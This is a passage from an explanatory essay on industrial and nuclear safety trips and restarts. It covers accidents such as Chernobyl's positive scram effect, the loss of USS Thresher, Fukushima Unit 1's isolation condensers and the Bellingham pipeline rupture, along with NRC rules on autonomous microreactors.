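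The best-known example is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, which killed 15 people. Operators were restarting a distillation tower after maintenance and pumped in liquid for about three hours with the outlet closed. The tower overfilled, and flammable liquid escaped and ignited. The Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery had started the tower even though staff had reported faults in its level indicator and a pressure control valve. Most of the tower's start-ups in the previous five years had involved unusually high liquid levels, and their success probably made the practice seem safe.

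The September 1998 accident at Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia is closer to a restart after a trip. Pumps that circulated warm oil tripped and stayed off for hours. Without the oil, a heat exchanger that normally ran at about 100 °C cooled to around −48 °C, and its steel became brittle. When operators restored the flow, the warm oil cracked the exchanger. The escaping gas caught fire, two workers died, and most of the state of Victoria lost its gas supply for more than two weeks.

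A plant's condition can change while it is stopped. At Longford, restarting the pumps immediately would have been much safer than restarting them several hours later. Operators therefore need to know what caused the trip and what has changed since.

Reactors have had start-up accidents too. In January 1961, three men were reconnecting the control rods of SL-1, a small army reactor in Idaho, so it could restart after a holiday shutdown. One of them lifted the central rod about half a metre by hand. The reactivity rose past the point where prompt neutrons alone sustain the reaction, and the resulting steam explosion killed all three. An automatic trip could not have saved them, because the power surge was over within milliseconds.

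### Pressure to restart

The evidence that production pressure causes bad restarts comes mostly from accident investigations. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting and production pressure from BP's senior managers had weakened safety at Texas City. It also investigated a runaway reaction that killed two workers in 2008 at a Bayer CropScience plant in West Virginia. Bayer had begun restarting a pesticide unit before finishing its equipment checks, and operators had bypassed a safety interlock that was hindering the start-up.

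These cases show that pressure can have this effect, but not how often, because nobody investigates the hurried restarts that go well. Salem is also weaker evidence of pressure than it first appears. The NRC found that the company reviewed each trip but had no formal procedure for doing so, which is enough to explain why nobody noticed the failed breakers.

Giving the decision to a regulator reduces the pressure but does not remove it. In late 2001, the NRC let the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio run about six weeks past the date by which the agency had wanted it inspected for cracks. When workers inspected it, they found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced the delay. That decision was about when to shut down, but the same costs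 would weigh on when to restart.

### Reactors without an operator on site

Under the rules for today's large American reactors, only licensed operators may work the controls, so a restart needs a person. Two newer sets of rules loosen this requirement for other designs.

The first, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. The law firm Perkins Coie describes a new category of plant that can meet the safety criteria without relying on people to limit the effects of an accident. Such a plant can use "generally licensed" operators instead of individually licensed ones.

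Part 53 also permits load following, in which a reactor automatically changes its output in response to outside signals. K&L Gates, another law firm, notes that the older rules do not allow this. Software can therefore raise a reactor's power without a person approving each change. This is still different from an automatic restart, which follows a shutdown whose cause someone needs to establish.

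Part 57 would go further. The NRC proposed it in May 2026 for microreactors and similar designs, which would produce a few kilowatts to tens of megawatts. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) gives 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final rule. Part 57 was apparently still a proposal in late October, since *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the same executive order.

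NRC's *Proposed Part 57* lists remote and autonomous operation as features an applicant could include in a design. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet. In *Part 57*, a commentary on the proposal, Devanney writes that a plant could in theory have no staff on site. He also describes an "operator independent" category for plants that need no operator action to keep the radiation dose outside the plant below a set limit.

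None of these accounts mentions a reactor restarting itself after a trip. The term "operator independent" refers to a plant staying safe when nobody acts, not to restarting. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* notes that the NRC asked for public comments on remote and autonomous operation, so its position may not have been settled. Under the proposal, an automatic restart would probably depend on what the applicant asked for and what the NRC accepted in that plant's licence.

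A remote operator might not be much of a safeguard. If a software fault tripped 20 identical microreactors at once, one person in a distant control room would have to decide on 20 restarts with little chance to inspect the equipment. A wrong diagnosis would affect all 20 reactors.

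## Chernobyl: how a scram raised the reactor's power

On 26 April 1986, at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine, an operator pressed the scram button during a test, and the control rods started to move into the core. In their first few seconds of movement, the rods probably raised the reactor's power instead of lowering it, and the reactor exploded when they were about halfway in. Engineers call such a rise the positive scram effect.

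The IAEA's 1992 volume contains three accounts of the accident. In the main text, the agency's advisory group corrects its own 1986 report, which had relied on Soviet experts who blamed the operators and did not mention the fault in the rods. One annex is by the Soviet regulator's commission, and the other is by a working group that included the heads of the institutes that designed the reactor.

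### Graphite below the absorber

The reactor was an RBMK. Its core was built of graphite blocks and measured 7 metres high and 11.8 metres across. Vertical tubes through the graphite held the fuel and the water that cooled it. Graphite slows neutrons, which makes them better at splitting uranium, and absorbs few of them. The water carried the heat away but also absorbed some neutrons.

Each control rod moved in its own water-filled channel. Because water absorbs neutrons, the designers hung a length of graphite, called a displacer, below the rod's absorber. As the absorber left the core, the displacer took its place and kept most of the water out. Moving the rod therefore changed the reactivity more than it would have if water had replaced the absorber.

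The displacer was 4.5 metres long, much shorter than the core. With the rod fully withdrawn, the absorber sat just above the core, and the displacer hung in the middle of it with 1.25 metres of water above and 1.25 metres below. When such a rod started to fall, it had two opposite effects:

- At the top of the core, the absorber replaced water, which lowered the reactivity.
- At the bottom, the displacer pushed water out of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reactivity there rose.

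The rise at the bottom ended once the rod had moved 1.25 metres, because by then the displacer had pushed out all the water below it. At the normal speed of 0.4 metres a second, this took about 3 seconds. Full insertion took 18 seconds, mainly because the rod fitted closely in its channel and the water acted as a brake. The rods at Browns Ferry 3 were several times faster.

The danger came from rods that started at the very top. A rod that started well inside the core had no water left below its displacer, so it lowered the reactivity as soon as a scram moved it.

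The original 1965 draft of the design did not have this fault. According to the commission's history, its absorbers and displacers were 7 metres long and covered the whole height of the core, and 68 of its 212 rods were for emergencies. In the final design, most absorbers were 5 metres long and Unit 4 had 24 emergency rods. The commission noted that a slice of an RBMK core only 0.7 to 2 metres high could sustain a chain reaction by itself, depending on the state of the reactor. The displacers pushed water out of a slice 1.25 metres high at the bottom of the core.

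### When the net effect turns positive

A toy model with two zones and invented numbers shows when the rise at the bottom outweighs the fall at the top. To a good approximation, the effect of an absorber grows with the square of the neutron flux, a measure of how many neutrons pass through a place. Where the flux is high, the absorber catches more neutrons, and each one would also have done more to keep the chain reaction going.

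Suppose that every rod falls by one metre. If the flux were 1 everywhere, the absorbers at the top would take away 3 units of reactivity, and the graphite at the bottom would add 1 unit. The net change is then

Δρ = 1 × (flux at bottom)² − 3 × (flux at top)²

This is positive when the flux at the bottom is more than √3, or about 1.7, times the flux at the top.

| Flux at top | Flux at bottom | Fall at top | Rise at bottom | Net change |
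|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 1.0 | −3.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 | About 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 | +1.5 |

Before the accident, Unit 4 had a flux peak near the top of the core and a smaller one near the bottom, roughly as in the second row, where the model gives a fall in reactivity. But the core was so tall that its two halves behaved almost like separate reactors, especially with a band of neutron-absorbing xenon-135 between them. The absorbers lowered the flux at the top but had little effect at the bottom, where the reactivity had risen. Within seconds, the flux could shift to resemble the last row, and the net effect on reactivity would become positive. The computer models in the working group's annex follow this sequence, with reactivity falling for about a second and then rising as the power moves to the bottom of the core.

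The effect also depends on how many rods start partway in. RBMK operators measured this with the operating reactivity margin, which expresses the absorption of all the inserted rods as a number of standard rods. For example, about 100 rods, each lowered 1.4 metres, gave a margin of about 30. The IAEA volume gives the results of calculations that Soviet researchers made after the accident:

| Margin in equivalent rods | Effect of a scram |
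|---|---|
| About 30 | Strongly lowers the reactivity |
| About 15 | Lowers it by less than β in the first 6 seconds |
| 7 | Raises it for the first 8 seconds |

As before, β is the threshold for growth on prompt neutrons alone.

### Unit 4 before the scram

The test was meant to show whether a turbine that had lost its steam could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. Operators began reducing the reactor's power just after 1 a.m. on 25 April. That afternoon, the regional grid controller asked them to postpone the test, so they held the reactor at about half power until 11:10 p.m.

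At 00:28, during a switch between control systems, the power fell from about 500 MW of heat to 30 MW or less. The commission could not establish why. At such low power, xenon built up in the core, and the operators withdrew control rods to compensate. By about 01:00 they had steadied the reactor at 200 MW, or 6% of full power, instead of the 700 MW specified in the test plan.

By 01:22:30, the margin had fallen to about 8 equivalent rods. The operating rules required an immediate shutdown at 15, and the operators had already broken this rule for several hours on 25 April. They did not know the margin was this low, though. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result. After the accident, engineers at another plant calculated the final value from a magnetic tape. They got 1.9 rods with a standard flux shape and 6 to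 8 with the real shape.

The operators had learned that the margin mattered for keeping the power evenly spread through the core, but their procedures did not connect it with the ability to scram. The 15-rod rule was also flawed because an operator who found the margin far below 15 and obeyed the rule by scramming would have set off the effect that made a low margin dangerous.

Steam made the reactor even more unstable. When water boils away in an RBMK, it stops absorbing neutrons, but the graphite keeps slowing them. More steam therefore increases reactivity, which produces more heat and more steam. Engineers call the change in reactivity for a given change in steam the void coefficient, and in this reactor it was positive. In the American reactors described earlier, extra steam lowers the power because those reactors use water to slow neutrons.

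The designers had calculated that if all the water boiled away, the reactivity would rise by 2β at first and then fall below zero, shutting the reactor down. Calculations from 1980 onwards gave a rise of about 5β. Measurements at working reactors had also shown that the void coefficient rose as the fuel aged and staff removed the fixed absorbers. A new core had about 240 of these, and Unit 4 had one left.

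At 200 MW, the core contained very little steam, so plenty of water was left to boil. The water entered the core only about 3 °C below its boiling point, according to the commission. A small rise in power could therefore produce a lot of steam in the lower part of the core, where the displacers were about to add reactivity.

### From the button to the explosion

The test began at 01:23:04, when the valves that fed steam to the turbine closed. Four of the eight main pumps slowed with the turbine, and over the next 35 seconds the water flow fell by 10 to 15%. This added a little steam, but the automatic control rods could compensate for it, and the recorded power did not rise. The commission found nothing in this period that called for the operators to intervene.

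| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:23:40 | An operator presses the emergency button, and the rods start to move in |
| 01:23:43 | Alarms show high power and a fast power rise, with power above 530 MW |
| 01:23:47 | Flow drops by 40% in the pumps that were not part of the test |
| 01:23:49 | An alarm shows high pressure around the core, a sign of a burst fuel channel, and the rod drives lose power |
| 01:24 | The operating log records severe shocks and says the rods have stopped before reaching the bottom |

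The commission never established why the operator pressed the button. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer, had written the test programme and was in the control room. His explanation, in a 1995 article in Nuclear Engineering International, was that the test was over, the room was calm, and the staff wanted to shut the reactor down.

This scram was manual, but an automatic one would have moved the same rods at the same speed. Two automatic scram signals came at 01:23:43, when the scram was already under way. The accident is therefore evidence about what a trip can do once it starts, but not about how well automatic systems detect the need for one.

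In one calculation by Soviet institutes, the result depended heavily on how power was distributed in the core when the rods began to move. Varying the initial power density within a range of 20% changed the reactor's total power after 6.5 seconds from 31 to 64 times its starting value. Starting from 200 MW, the power would reach 6,200 or 12,800 MW, about two or four times the reactor's full power, nearly all of it in the lowest 2 metres of the core. Of the roughly 1,660 fuel assemblies, 5 would reach a fuel temperature high enough to destroy them in the milder case and 40 in the worse one.

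Even five burst channels were probably too many, because the pipes that relieved pressure around the core could cope with only two at once. According to the commission, damage to three or four assemblies was enough to start lifting the 2,000-tonne cover plate above the core. The rising plate jammed the rods and tore open more channels. The sudden loss of pressure turned the remaining water to steam, which added far more reactivity than the displacers had. An overview in Nuclear Engineering International puts peak power at between 140 and 400 times full power.

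A main charge against the operators in 1986 was that they had disabled a trip that would have scrammed the reactor when both turbines stopped. The advisory group said in its first report that this trip would have saved the reactor. In its second report, it said that normal procedures required staff to disable the trip at such low power, and that leaving it on might well have destroyed the reactor as soon as the turbine stopped. The trip would have inserted the same rods into nearly the same core 36 seconds before the actual scram.

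### The 1983 measurements and the 1984 letter

Soviet engineers measured the positive scram effect in November and December 1983, more than two years before the accident. They were testing the rods of two new reactors, Unit 1 at Ignalina in Lithuania and Chernobyl Unit 4 itself.

The Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the reactor's physics, took the measurements seriously. On 23 December 1983, it wrote that halving a reactor's power, for example after losing a turbine, could reduce the margin and distort the flux so much that a scram might add reactivity. It thought it likely that "a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations".

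NIKIET, the Moscow institute that designed the reactor, sent a letter about the problem on 2 February 1984. Its addressees included the directors of the Ignalina and Chernobyl plants. Forgotten Chernobyl, a website about the accident, has an unofficial English translation. (The site's introduction credits the letter to operators at Ignalina, but a deputy head of NIKIET signed it.) The letter lists the largest rises in reactivity seen as the rods began to move:

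- 0.01β for a manual control rod
- 0.03β for four automatic control rods together
- 0.03β for the 24 emergency rods together

NIKIET explained the cause correctly, including the columns of water above and below the displacer, but reassured readers that a scram of all the rods had never produced a rise. In normal operation, up to a few dozen rods were partway into the core, and their movement outweighed the effect of the others. A rise would occur only if rods started from the very top and the flux was high near the bottom.

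This reassurance reasonably summarized what NIKIET had seen, but it depended on operators always keeping enough rods partway in. If the reactor ran for a long time at reduced power, xenon would build up and operators would withdraw rods to compensate, which would remove that protection. The Kurchatov letter had already described part of this sequence.

A rough calculation shows why even these small measurements should have caused more concern. The emergency rods added an average of 0.00125β each. About 175 of the reactor's 211 rods entered from above and had displacers, so at that average they would add 0.22β if they all started from the top. The 139 manual rods alone would add 1.4β if each matched the highest value measured for a single manual rod. Neither total is reliable, because the flux varies across the core and rods affect one another. But even with the lower total, steam would only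 have to add another 0.78β to reach β. If boiling away all the water adds 5β, and each part of the water contributes equally, losing about 16% of it would be enough.

NIKIET and others had several remedies in mind:

| Proposed remedy | What happened before the accident |
|---|---|
| Push the short rods below the core upwards during a scram (1977) | Most RBMK units, including Chernobyl 4, did not adopt it |
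| Lengthen the joint between absorber and displacer, so no water stays below the displacer | Not carried out |
| Remove the displacers and cool the channels with a thin film of water | Not carried out, although an early version of the design had included it |
| Allow no more than 150 rods to be fully withdrawn, and keep the rest at least 0.5 metres in | Never added to the operating procedures |

NIKIET had found the right mechanism, but its last remedy, though cheap, was too weak to prevent the dangerous state. The commission calculated that a reactor could meet this restriction with a margin of only 3 to 5 rods, well below the existing limit of 15. According to the commission, the plant's operators heard nothing about this and continued to expect a scram to work under all conditions.

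There may have been other signs. Dyatlov wrote that operators had sometimes seen alarms for high power or a fast power rise just after a scram. Nobody could explain the alarms, so the operators assumed they were false. The instrument that recorded power responded too slowly to show a short surge. Dyatlov had served nearly four years in prison over the accident and had strong reason to blame the design, but V. P. Volkov, who led research on RBMK safety at the Kurchatov Institute, also wrote about repeated unusual alarms after scrams. If the alarms reflected real surges, NIKIET's statement that full scrams had never raised the reactivity was wrong, and the plants already had evidence that they could.

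### Whether the rods alone were enough

By 1991, the Soviet institutes agreed that the rods could raise the reactivity, but disagreed about whether the rods could have destroyed the reactor without some other disturbance.

The records support the view that the control rods triggered the power surge. In 1986, the Kurchatov Institute compared the data with 13 explanations, including sabotage, a hydrogen explosion, a broken pipe and pumps that had stopped moving water, and found that only the effect of the rods' displacers fitted. A separate study by the pumps' designers found that the pumps kept water flowing steadily until the surge.

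NIKIET's calculation also showed the power moving to the bottom of the core after the scram, but the surge was too small to damage the fuel. NIKIET concluded in 1990 that something else must have contributed, such as failing pumps, water boiling as it entered the core, a small leak or a steam valve that opened briefly.

The commission rejected this. NIKIET could not guarantee the accuracy of its method, and had itself found that small changes in the starting conditions greatly changed the result. After four years of trying, no one had produced quantitative evidence for the other causes. NIKIET also had an interest in the answer, since it had designed the rods. But the commission had no model of its own, so its confidence rested partly on its choice between other institutes' calculations.

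The 1991 working group compared three models, all of which combined the behaviour of neutrons with that of the cooling water. They gave very different surges:

| Model | Highest power, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| NIKIET | 3.5 times |
| Institute for Nuclear Power Plant Operation, with the Kiev Institute of Nuclear Research | About 9 times |
| Kurchatov Institute | About 80 times |

None of the models reproduced the alarms at 01:23:43, three seconds after the button was pressed. To exceed 530 MW by then, the power had to rise to more than 2.6 times its starting value while the displacers were still pushing out water. This is the best evidence that the models, or the explanation based on the rods, were incomplete.

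Dyatlov answered that the computer recorded times in whole seconds, so the real gap could have been almost four seconds, and by then the Kurchatov curve was high enough. The gap could equally have been close to two seconds, which would make the problem worse. But another of the plant's records shows the button being pressed at 01:23:39, which favours the longer gap.

The advisory group chose not to decide whether the scram was the final step in the accident. It thought that steam formed as the pumps slowed had probably added some reactivity and that the rods were probably "a decisive contributory factor". It wrote that the answer "does not really matter", because the fault existed and could have caused the accident. That reasoning is sensible for deciding what to repair. A positive void coefficient could also have destroyed the reactor after a large pipe break, even with better rods.

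Dyatlov objected that if the scram only made a power surge worse, there should have been a surge before it, and no record shows one. He cited a calculation in which the slowing pumps added a reactivity of only 0.00024, or about 0.04β, which the automatic control rods could handle. He seems right on this point. The commission also found no rise in power before the button was pressed, and it identified pressing the button as the event that started the accident.

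He is less convincing about the margin. He calculated that a margin of 8 rods instead of 15 changed the reactivity effect of steam by 0.14 percentage points, when that effect was already 2.5 to 3%. This may well be correct, but a low margin also means that more rods start from the top, which is why the scram added reactivity. The advisory group added that rods parked at the top would have weakened the scram even without the design fault. However, a weak scram would probably still have shut down a reactor whose power was steady.

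Later modelling has tended to assign the rods and the steam separate roles in the accident. In a simplified analysis that Bertrand Mercier and colleagues published in 2021, the rods caused an initial rise in power that was enough to break many of the pressure tubes. The water in those tubes then flashed to steam, which caused the main surge. A simplified model cannot establish how large the initial rise was, but this sequence explains how a modest rise could have led to a very large explosion. The commission had proposed a similar sequence 30 years earlier.

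The scram most likely started the accident, and steam supplied most of the energy. Operator error still mattered, because the staff had continued with a test in a state that nobody had analysed. But the commission described how an RBMK could get into a similar state without any mistake. If a reactor at full power with a margin of 26 rods went through an automatic partial power reduction, which its designers preferred to a scram, xenon could bring the margin below 15 rods about an hour later, at 200 to 300 MW. Any scram after that, manual or automatic, might have the same result.

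### Repairs to the remaining RBMKs

Less than a month and a half after the accident, the Soviet authorities announced the first repairs. They would move the rods' upper stops so that every rod entering from above stayed at least 1.2 metres inside the core. This left almost no water below the displacers for a scram to push out. The change required no new rods, and the plants could have made it in 1984. However, the rods would then have absorbed more neutrons in normal operation and made the fuel less economical.

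Permanent changes followed over the next few years. The IAEA volume describes these as the most important:

- New control rods have a longer absorber and leave no column of water at the bottom of the channel.
- Improved drives insert the rods in 12 seconds instead of 18.
- A separate fast system has 24 rods that fall through gas, in channels cooled by a thin film of water. It lowers the reactivity by more than 2β in less than 2.5 seconds.
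- Between 80 and 90 fixed absorbers, together with more highly enriched fuel, reduce the effect of steam. Boiling away all the water now adds roughly 1β instead of 5β.
- Operators normally keep a margin of 43 to 48 rods, must shut down at 30, and can see the current value on the control panel.

Plants also stopped running RBMKs steadily below 700 MW. Dyatlov thought this figure had no technical basis. He had chosen 700 MW for the test programme himself, because he expected to test some large steam valves at the same time. He also believed the old design could have exploded at that power. The commission thought the accident might not have happened at 700 MW, but said nobody had done the calculations to check.

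The fast system and the smaller steam effect matter more than any power limit because, if all the cooling water boiled away, the fast rods alone could now remove about twice as much reactivity as the steam added. Before the accident, the steam could add 5β, and a scram from a low margin could add reactivity for its first eight seconds.

Engineers tested the fast system at full scale at the Ignalina and Leningrad plants in 1987 and 1988, and it performed as designed. The working group also reran its three models with the modified reactor, starting from the conditions on the night of the accident. This time all three showed the reactor shutting down quickly enough. The tests are the stronger evidence, since none of the models had reproduced the accident's first three seconds.

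## Other trips that caused harm

The scram at Chernobyl worsened the hazard that it should have stopped. Trips can do harm in other ways too, and each way calls for a different remedy. Harmful trips fall roughly into four kinds:

- The action worsens the hazard it answers, as the RBMK's rods did.
- The action removes something that people need for another purpose, such as a submarine's propulsion or a reactor's cooling.
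- The plant would be safe once stopped, but the sudden change damages it. For example, a valve that closes on a moving column of liquid can burst the pipe.
- One disturbance trips many units at once, when any one of those trips would have been harmless.

### USS Thresher

On 10 April 1963, the American nuclear submarine USS Thresher made a test dive about 220 miles (350 km) east of Cape Cod, after nine months in a shipyard. Its maximum operating depth was 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), nearly twice that of earlier American submarines. At about 9:13 a.m., the crew reported "minor difficulties" to their escort ship and said they were trying to blow water out of the ballast tanks. Five minutes later the hull collapsed, killing all 129 men on board.

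A submarine that becomes too heavy can use compressed air to blow water out of its tanks, or use its engines to drive itself upwards. At great depth it relies mainly on the engines. The U.S. Navy court of inquiry calculated that a 2-inch hole at 700 feet would let in 7.9 tons of water a minute, while Thresher's compressed air could expel 12.4 tons a minute. A 4-inch hole would let in four times as much water. At 1,300 feet, water would come in faster and the air would push it out more slowly.

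The court thought that a pipe had probably burst in Thresher's engine room and that the water had disrupted the electrical supply, causing the reactor to scram. The reactor's coolant pumps were running at fast speed and needed power from the ship's steam-driven generators. If the generators stopped, the pumps stopped too, and the reactor scrammed automatically because fuel can overheat without a flow of water. A battery-powered emergency motor could drive the ship at only about 5 knots. In the court's most probable reconstruction, the engines worked until at least 9:12:30. The court thought that if they had worked much longer, Thresher could have surfaced with a break in any pipe except the largest.

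Such a scram was correct under its own rule, which protected the reactor core. The rule's designers seem to have assumed that the crew could do without the engines while dealing with the cause. That assumption was reasonable near the surface, but Thresher had about seven minutes left when the pumps stopped or slowed at 9:11.

The recovery procedure on the submarine Thresher made the loss of power worse. It required the crew to shut off steam to the engine room after a scram, which stopped the main engines, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *What Did the Thresher Disaster Court of Inquiry Find*. Hyman Rickover, the admiral in charge of the Navy's reactors, testified that the heat left in the plant could have made enough steam for the submarine to reach the surface. Most of this must have been heat stored in the water and metal, since the reactor would have produced little decay heat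 after nine months in a shipyard. Rickover had authorized a procedure for using this heat on the submarine George Washington but not on Thresher, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Was the Thresher Ready for Sea*.

Restarting the reactor also took too long. Rear Admiral John Maurer, who spoke for the submarine fleet, told a congressional committee that the crew had to follow "hard and fast and rigid procedures" to restart it. Duncan writes in *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* that Rickover called this argument nonsense, because operators were not robots and would do whatever was needed to save the ship. Rickover may have been right that a captain was free to depart from the procedures. But a crew with a few minutes to act will probably do what they have practised, so general permission to improvise is a poor substitute for an emergency procedure.

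A second fail-safe device may also have hurt the crew. If the ballast control panel lost electrical power, the valves on three of the four banks of compressed air closed automatically, and the fourth bank opened slowly. For 10 to 50 seconds, the crew would have had no air to blow the tanks. Closing the valves saved air, but at test depth the ship needed that air immediately. The court wanted the valves to stay open when they lost power. Ice could also block the air system's strainers, and did so in about 30 seconds during a test on Thresher's sister ship Tinosa.

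The Navy approved the use of leftover heat on all its nuclear submarines. Rickover shortened the restart and cut the number of conditions that could cause a scram, although he said both efforts had begun before the accident. The court also recommended running the coolant pumps at slow speed during deep dives. Slow pumps can run on battery power, so the reactor does not have to scram when the generators stop. The Navy also added an emergency system for blowing the tanks and set up SUBSAFE, a quality programme for the parts that keep water out or help a submarine recover from flooding.

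### What the acoustic recordings can settle

Bruce Rule analysed recordings from the Navy's underwater listening network in 1963 and testified to the court. In a letter reproduced in USS Virginia Base's *Information and Security Issues Associated with the Loss of the USS THRESHER*, he argues that the court was wrong about the flooding and that an electrical fault came first. According to his timeline, the frequency of the ship's main electrical supply became unstable at 9:09. At 9:11 the supply failed, the sound of the pumps vanished, and the reactor scrammed.

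Rule's main evidence against a flood is that he found no sound of one before the hull collapsed. Water entering at that depth forms a violent jet. When the court released such a jet against a piece of equipment in a dry dock, it recorded "tremendous force, spray, fog and noise". Rule adds that a crew facing a jet like that would not have reported minor difficulties.

Nobody can fully check this because the chart that Rule showed the court is missing, and the Navy has released a different one in its place. In July 1963, Rickover's staff reviewed the acoustic evidence with the specialists, who then warned against treating it as certain. Duncan writes that it was impossible to tell whether the reactor had slowed down at all. Rickover had a strong interest in that conclusion, but the court's own reconstruction was also doubtful. When the shipyard reran the most probable case with times from the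 escort's log and other corrections, the simulated submarine reached the surface.

Rule's timeline also doesn't explain why the crew started to blow the tanks at about 9:09:48, more than a minute before the pumps stopped. Something other than the scram was probably already wrong. The Day's *'Minor difficulties' enigma remains 55 years after Thresher tragedy* suggests that small leaks, too quiet for the listening network to detect, had made the ship heavy. In this account, the stern planes (the fins that control the ship's angle) had also jammed in the dive position, which forced the crew to stop. The U.S. Naval Institute also doubts that there was major flooding and estimates that Thresher was about 20,000 pounds (9 tonnes) too heavy, roughly 0.2% of its weight.

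A large flood now seems less likely than the court thought, but the U.S. Navy maintains that the evidence does not settle the cause. The scram matters more if there was no large flood. A submarine with a 4-inch hole might have sunk anyway, but one that was 0.2% too heavy could probably have driven itself to the surface if its engines had kept running and its diving planes had worked.

### The isolation condensers at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1

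After the earthquake of 11 March 2011, Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi depended on two isolation condensers to remove its decay heat. In each, steam from the reactor flows through tubes in a tank of water, condenses, and runs back to the reactor without a pump. According to the American Nuclear Society, the tank holds enough water for about eight hours, after which someone has to refill it.

The condensers' pipes passed through the wall of the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. A break outside the containment would let radioactive steam escape and drain water from the core. Each condenser therefore had logic that closed four valves, two inside the containment and two outside, if it detected a broken pipe. The logic was de-energize-to-trip, so it responded to a loss of control power as if a pipe had broken.

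Valves like these had already closed that afternoon without doing harm. An IAEA timeline shows that the main steam valves closed at 14:48, when the earthquake cut off outside power, and separated the reactor from its normal cooling. An alarm for a broken steam pipe also sounded, and the Japanese regulator later attributed it to the power loss. At 14:52 the isolation condensers started and took over the cooling.

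Operators stopped both condensers at 15:03 because the reactor was cooling faster than their procedures allowed. They then turned condenser A on and off by opening and closing one of its outer valves, 3A. They had just closed this valve when the tsunami flooded the plant's electrical equipment, including the batteries. The Japanese government's investigation committee concluded in its 2011 interim report that the loss of control power had triggered the signal to close all the valves. Each valve moved only as long as its own motor still had power. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that the valves closed almost completely and that the condensers did not work from then on.

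Some battery power came back in the evening, and control room lamps showed that valves 2A and 3A were shut. The operators had closed 3A themselves, but 2A normally stayed open, so the logic had evidently closed it. According to the plant owner's account in Modern Power Systems, operators opened both valves at 18:18 and the condenser gave off steam. Seven minutes later they closed 3A again because the steam had stopped, which suggested that the two inner valves were shut, and because they feared that the tank was short of water.

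By then it was probably too late to save the core. Unit 1 produced 1,380 MW of heat at full power, so its decay heat an hour after the scram was about 15 MW, enough to boil away roughly 35 tonnes of water an hour at the reactor's normal pressure. Later analyses put the start of fuel damage in the early evening.

The operators had already stopped the cooling by closing valve 3A, but the isolation logic made the cooling much harder to restore, because nobody could reach the valves inside the containment. The logic also misled managers at the plant, who believed for hours that the condenser was working. None of the operators had run an isolation condenser before that day.

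The valves closed as the rule required. The designers had assumed that a loss of control power would be a local fault and that other systems would cool the core while the condensers were isolated. The tsunami disabled those systems at the same time, so one event caused both the need for a safety system and its failure, as with the frozen latches in Ohio.

A designer has to decide whether it is worse to leave a broken pipe open or to shut off a working condenser. Closing the valves is probably right if the plant has other cooling, but they should stay open if it has none. GE Hitachi's BWRX-300 follows the second principle, so the valves that start its isolation condensers open when they lose power. In 2012 the NRC ordered owners of existing American plants to prepare ways of cooling the core through a long loss of AC power.

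### A pipeline valve and an ammonia freezer

On 10 June 1999, a gasoline pipeline ruptured in Bellingham, Washington, after a safety valve closed at a terminal further along the line. About 237,000 gallons (900 cubic metres) of gasoline ran into a creek and caught fire, killing two boys and a young man. The National Transportation Safety Board's 2002 report describes the sequence of events.

The pipes in the terminal could not withstand as much pressure as the main line, so a valve at the inlet closed automatically when the pressure got too high. This protected the terminal, but it also stopped a long column of moving gasoline. For a sudden stop, the rise in pressure is

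ΔP = ρ × c × v

Here ρ is the density of the liquid, c is the speed at which a pressure wave travels through it, and v is the speed of flow before the stop. Gasoline has a density of about 740 kg/m³, and the wave travels through it at around 1,000 m/s. Stopping gasoline that flows at 1.5 m/s (an invented figure) raises the pressure by about 1.1 million pascals, or 11 bar. The pumps upstream then raise the pressure further until someone stops them.

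On a long pipeline, even a slow valve closure can count as sudden. The full pressure rise occurs if the valve closes before the pressure wave can travel to the far end and back. That takes 60 seconds on a 30 km line, so a valve that closes in half a minute can still produce the full surge.

The inlet valve closed correctly, because the terminal's pressure was too high. The designers had assumed that a relief valve would divert gasoline to a tank before the pressure got that high, but the company had set up the relief valve wrongly and had not tested it under realistic conditions. The inlet valve had closed dozens of times in the six months since the terminal opened, and the company had never corrected the cause. The closures were easy to treat as a nuisance because each one protected the terminal.

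The trip was only one of several causes. A construction crew had damaged the pipe at Bellingham years earlier, and the Board thought that an undamaged pipe would probably have survived the surge. The company's control computer had also stopped responding at a critical moment. About 45 minutes after the rupture, the controllers restarted the line without knowing that it had burst, and pumped more gasoline into the creek. After the accident, American regulators required pipeline companies to regularly inspect lines near populated areas and repair any defects they find, which addresses weak pipes more directly than surges.

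Returning to normal operation can cause the same kind of damage. In August 2010, a power cut stopped the refrigeration system at Millard Refrigerated Services, a cold-storage plant in Theodore, Alabama. One of its freezers was defrosting, with hot ammonia gas in its coils. After the power returned, an operator cleared an alarm, which reset the control program. The program then started cooling without first slowly bleeding off the hot gas. Cold liquid met the gas, which condensed almost at once, and liquid rushed into the space it left. The shock broke a pipe on the roof and released over 32,000 pounds (14.5 tonnes) of ammonia.

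The US Chemical Safety Board reported that the cloud exposed more than 150 people and sent 32 of them to hospital. The program was written as if a reset always began from a known state. That is a mistake whether a power cut stopped the plant, as here, or a protective trip did. The Board advised companies to program such systems to bleed off the gas automatically after an interruption. It also found that operators had spent time trying to isolate the leak when they should have used the emergency stop, so a prompt trip would have reduced the harm.

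### Reactors that trip together

Power grids normally keep enough reserve to survive the loss of their largest generating unit. This works well if units fail independently. Suppose a country has four reactors and each trips 0.4 times a year, the recent American rate. The chance that two of them trip within the same ten minutes is then

4 × 0.4 × (3 × 0.4 × 10 / 525,600) = 0.000036 a year

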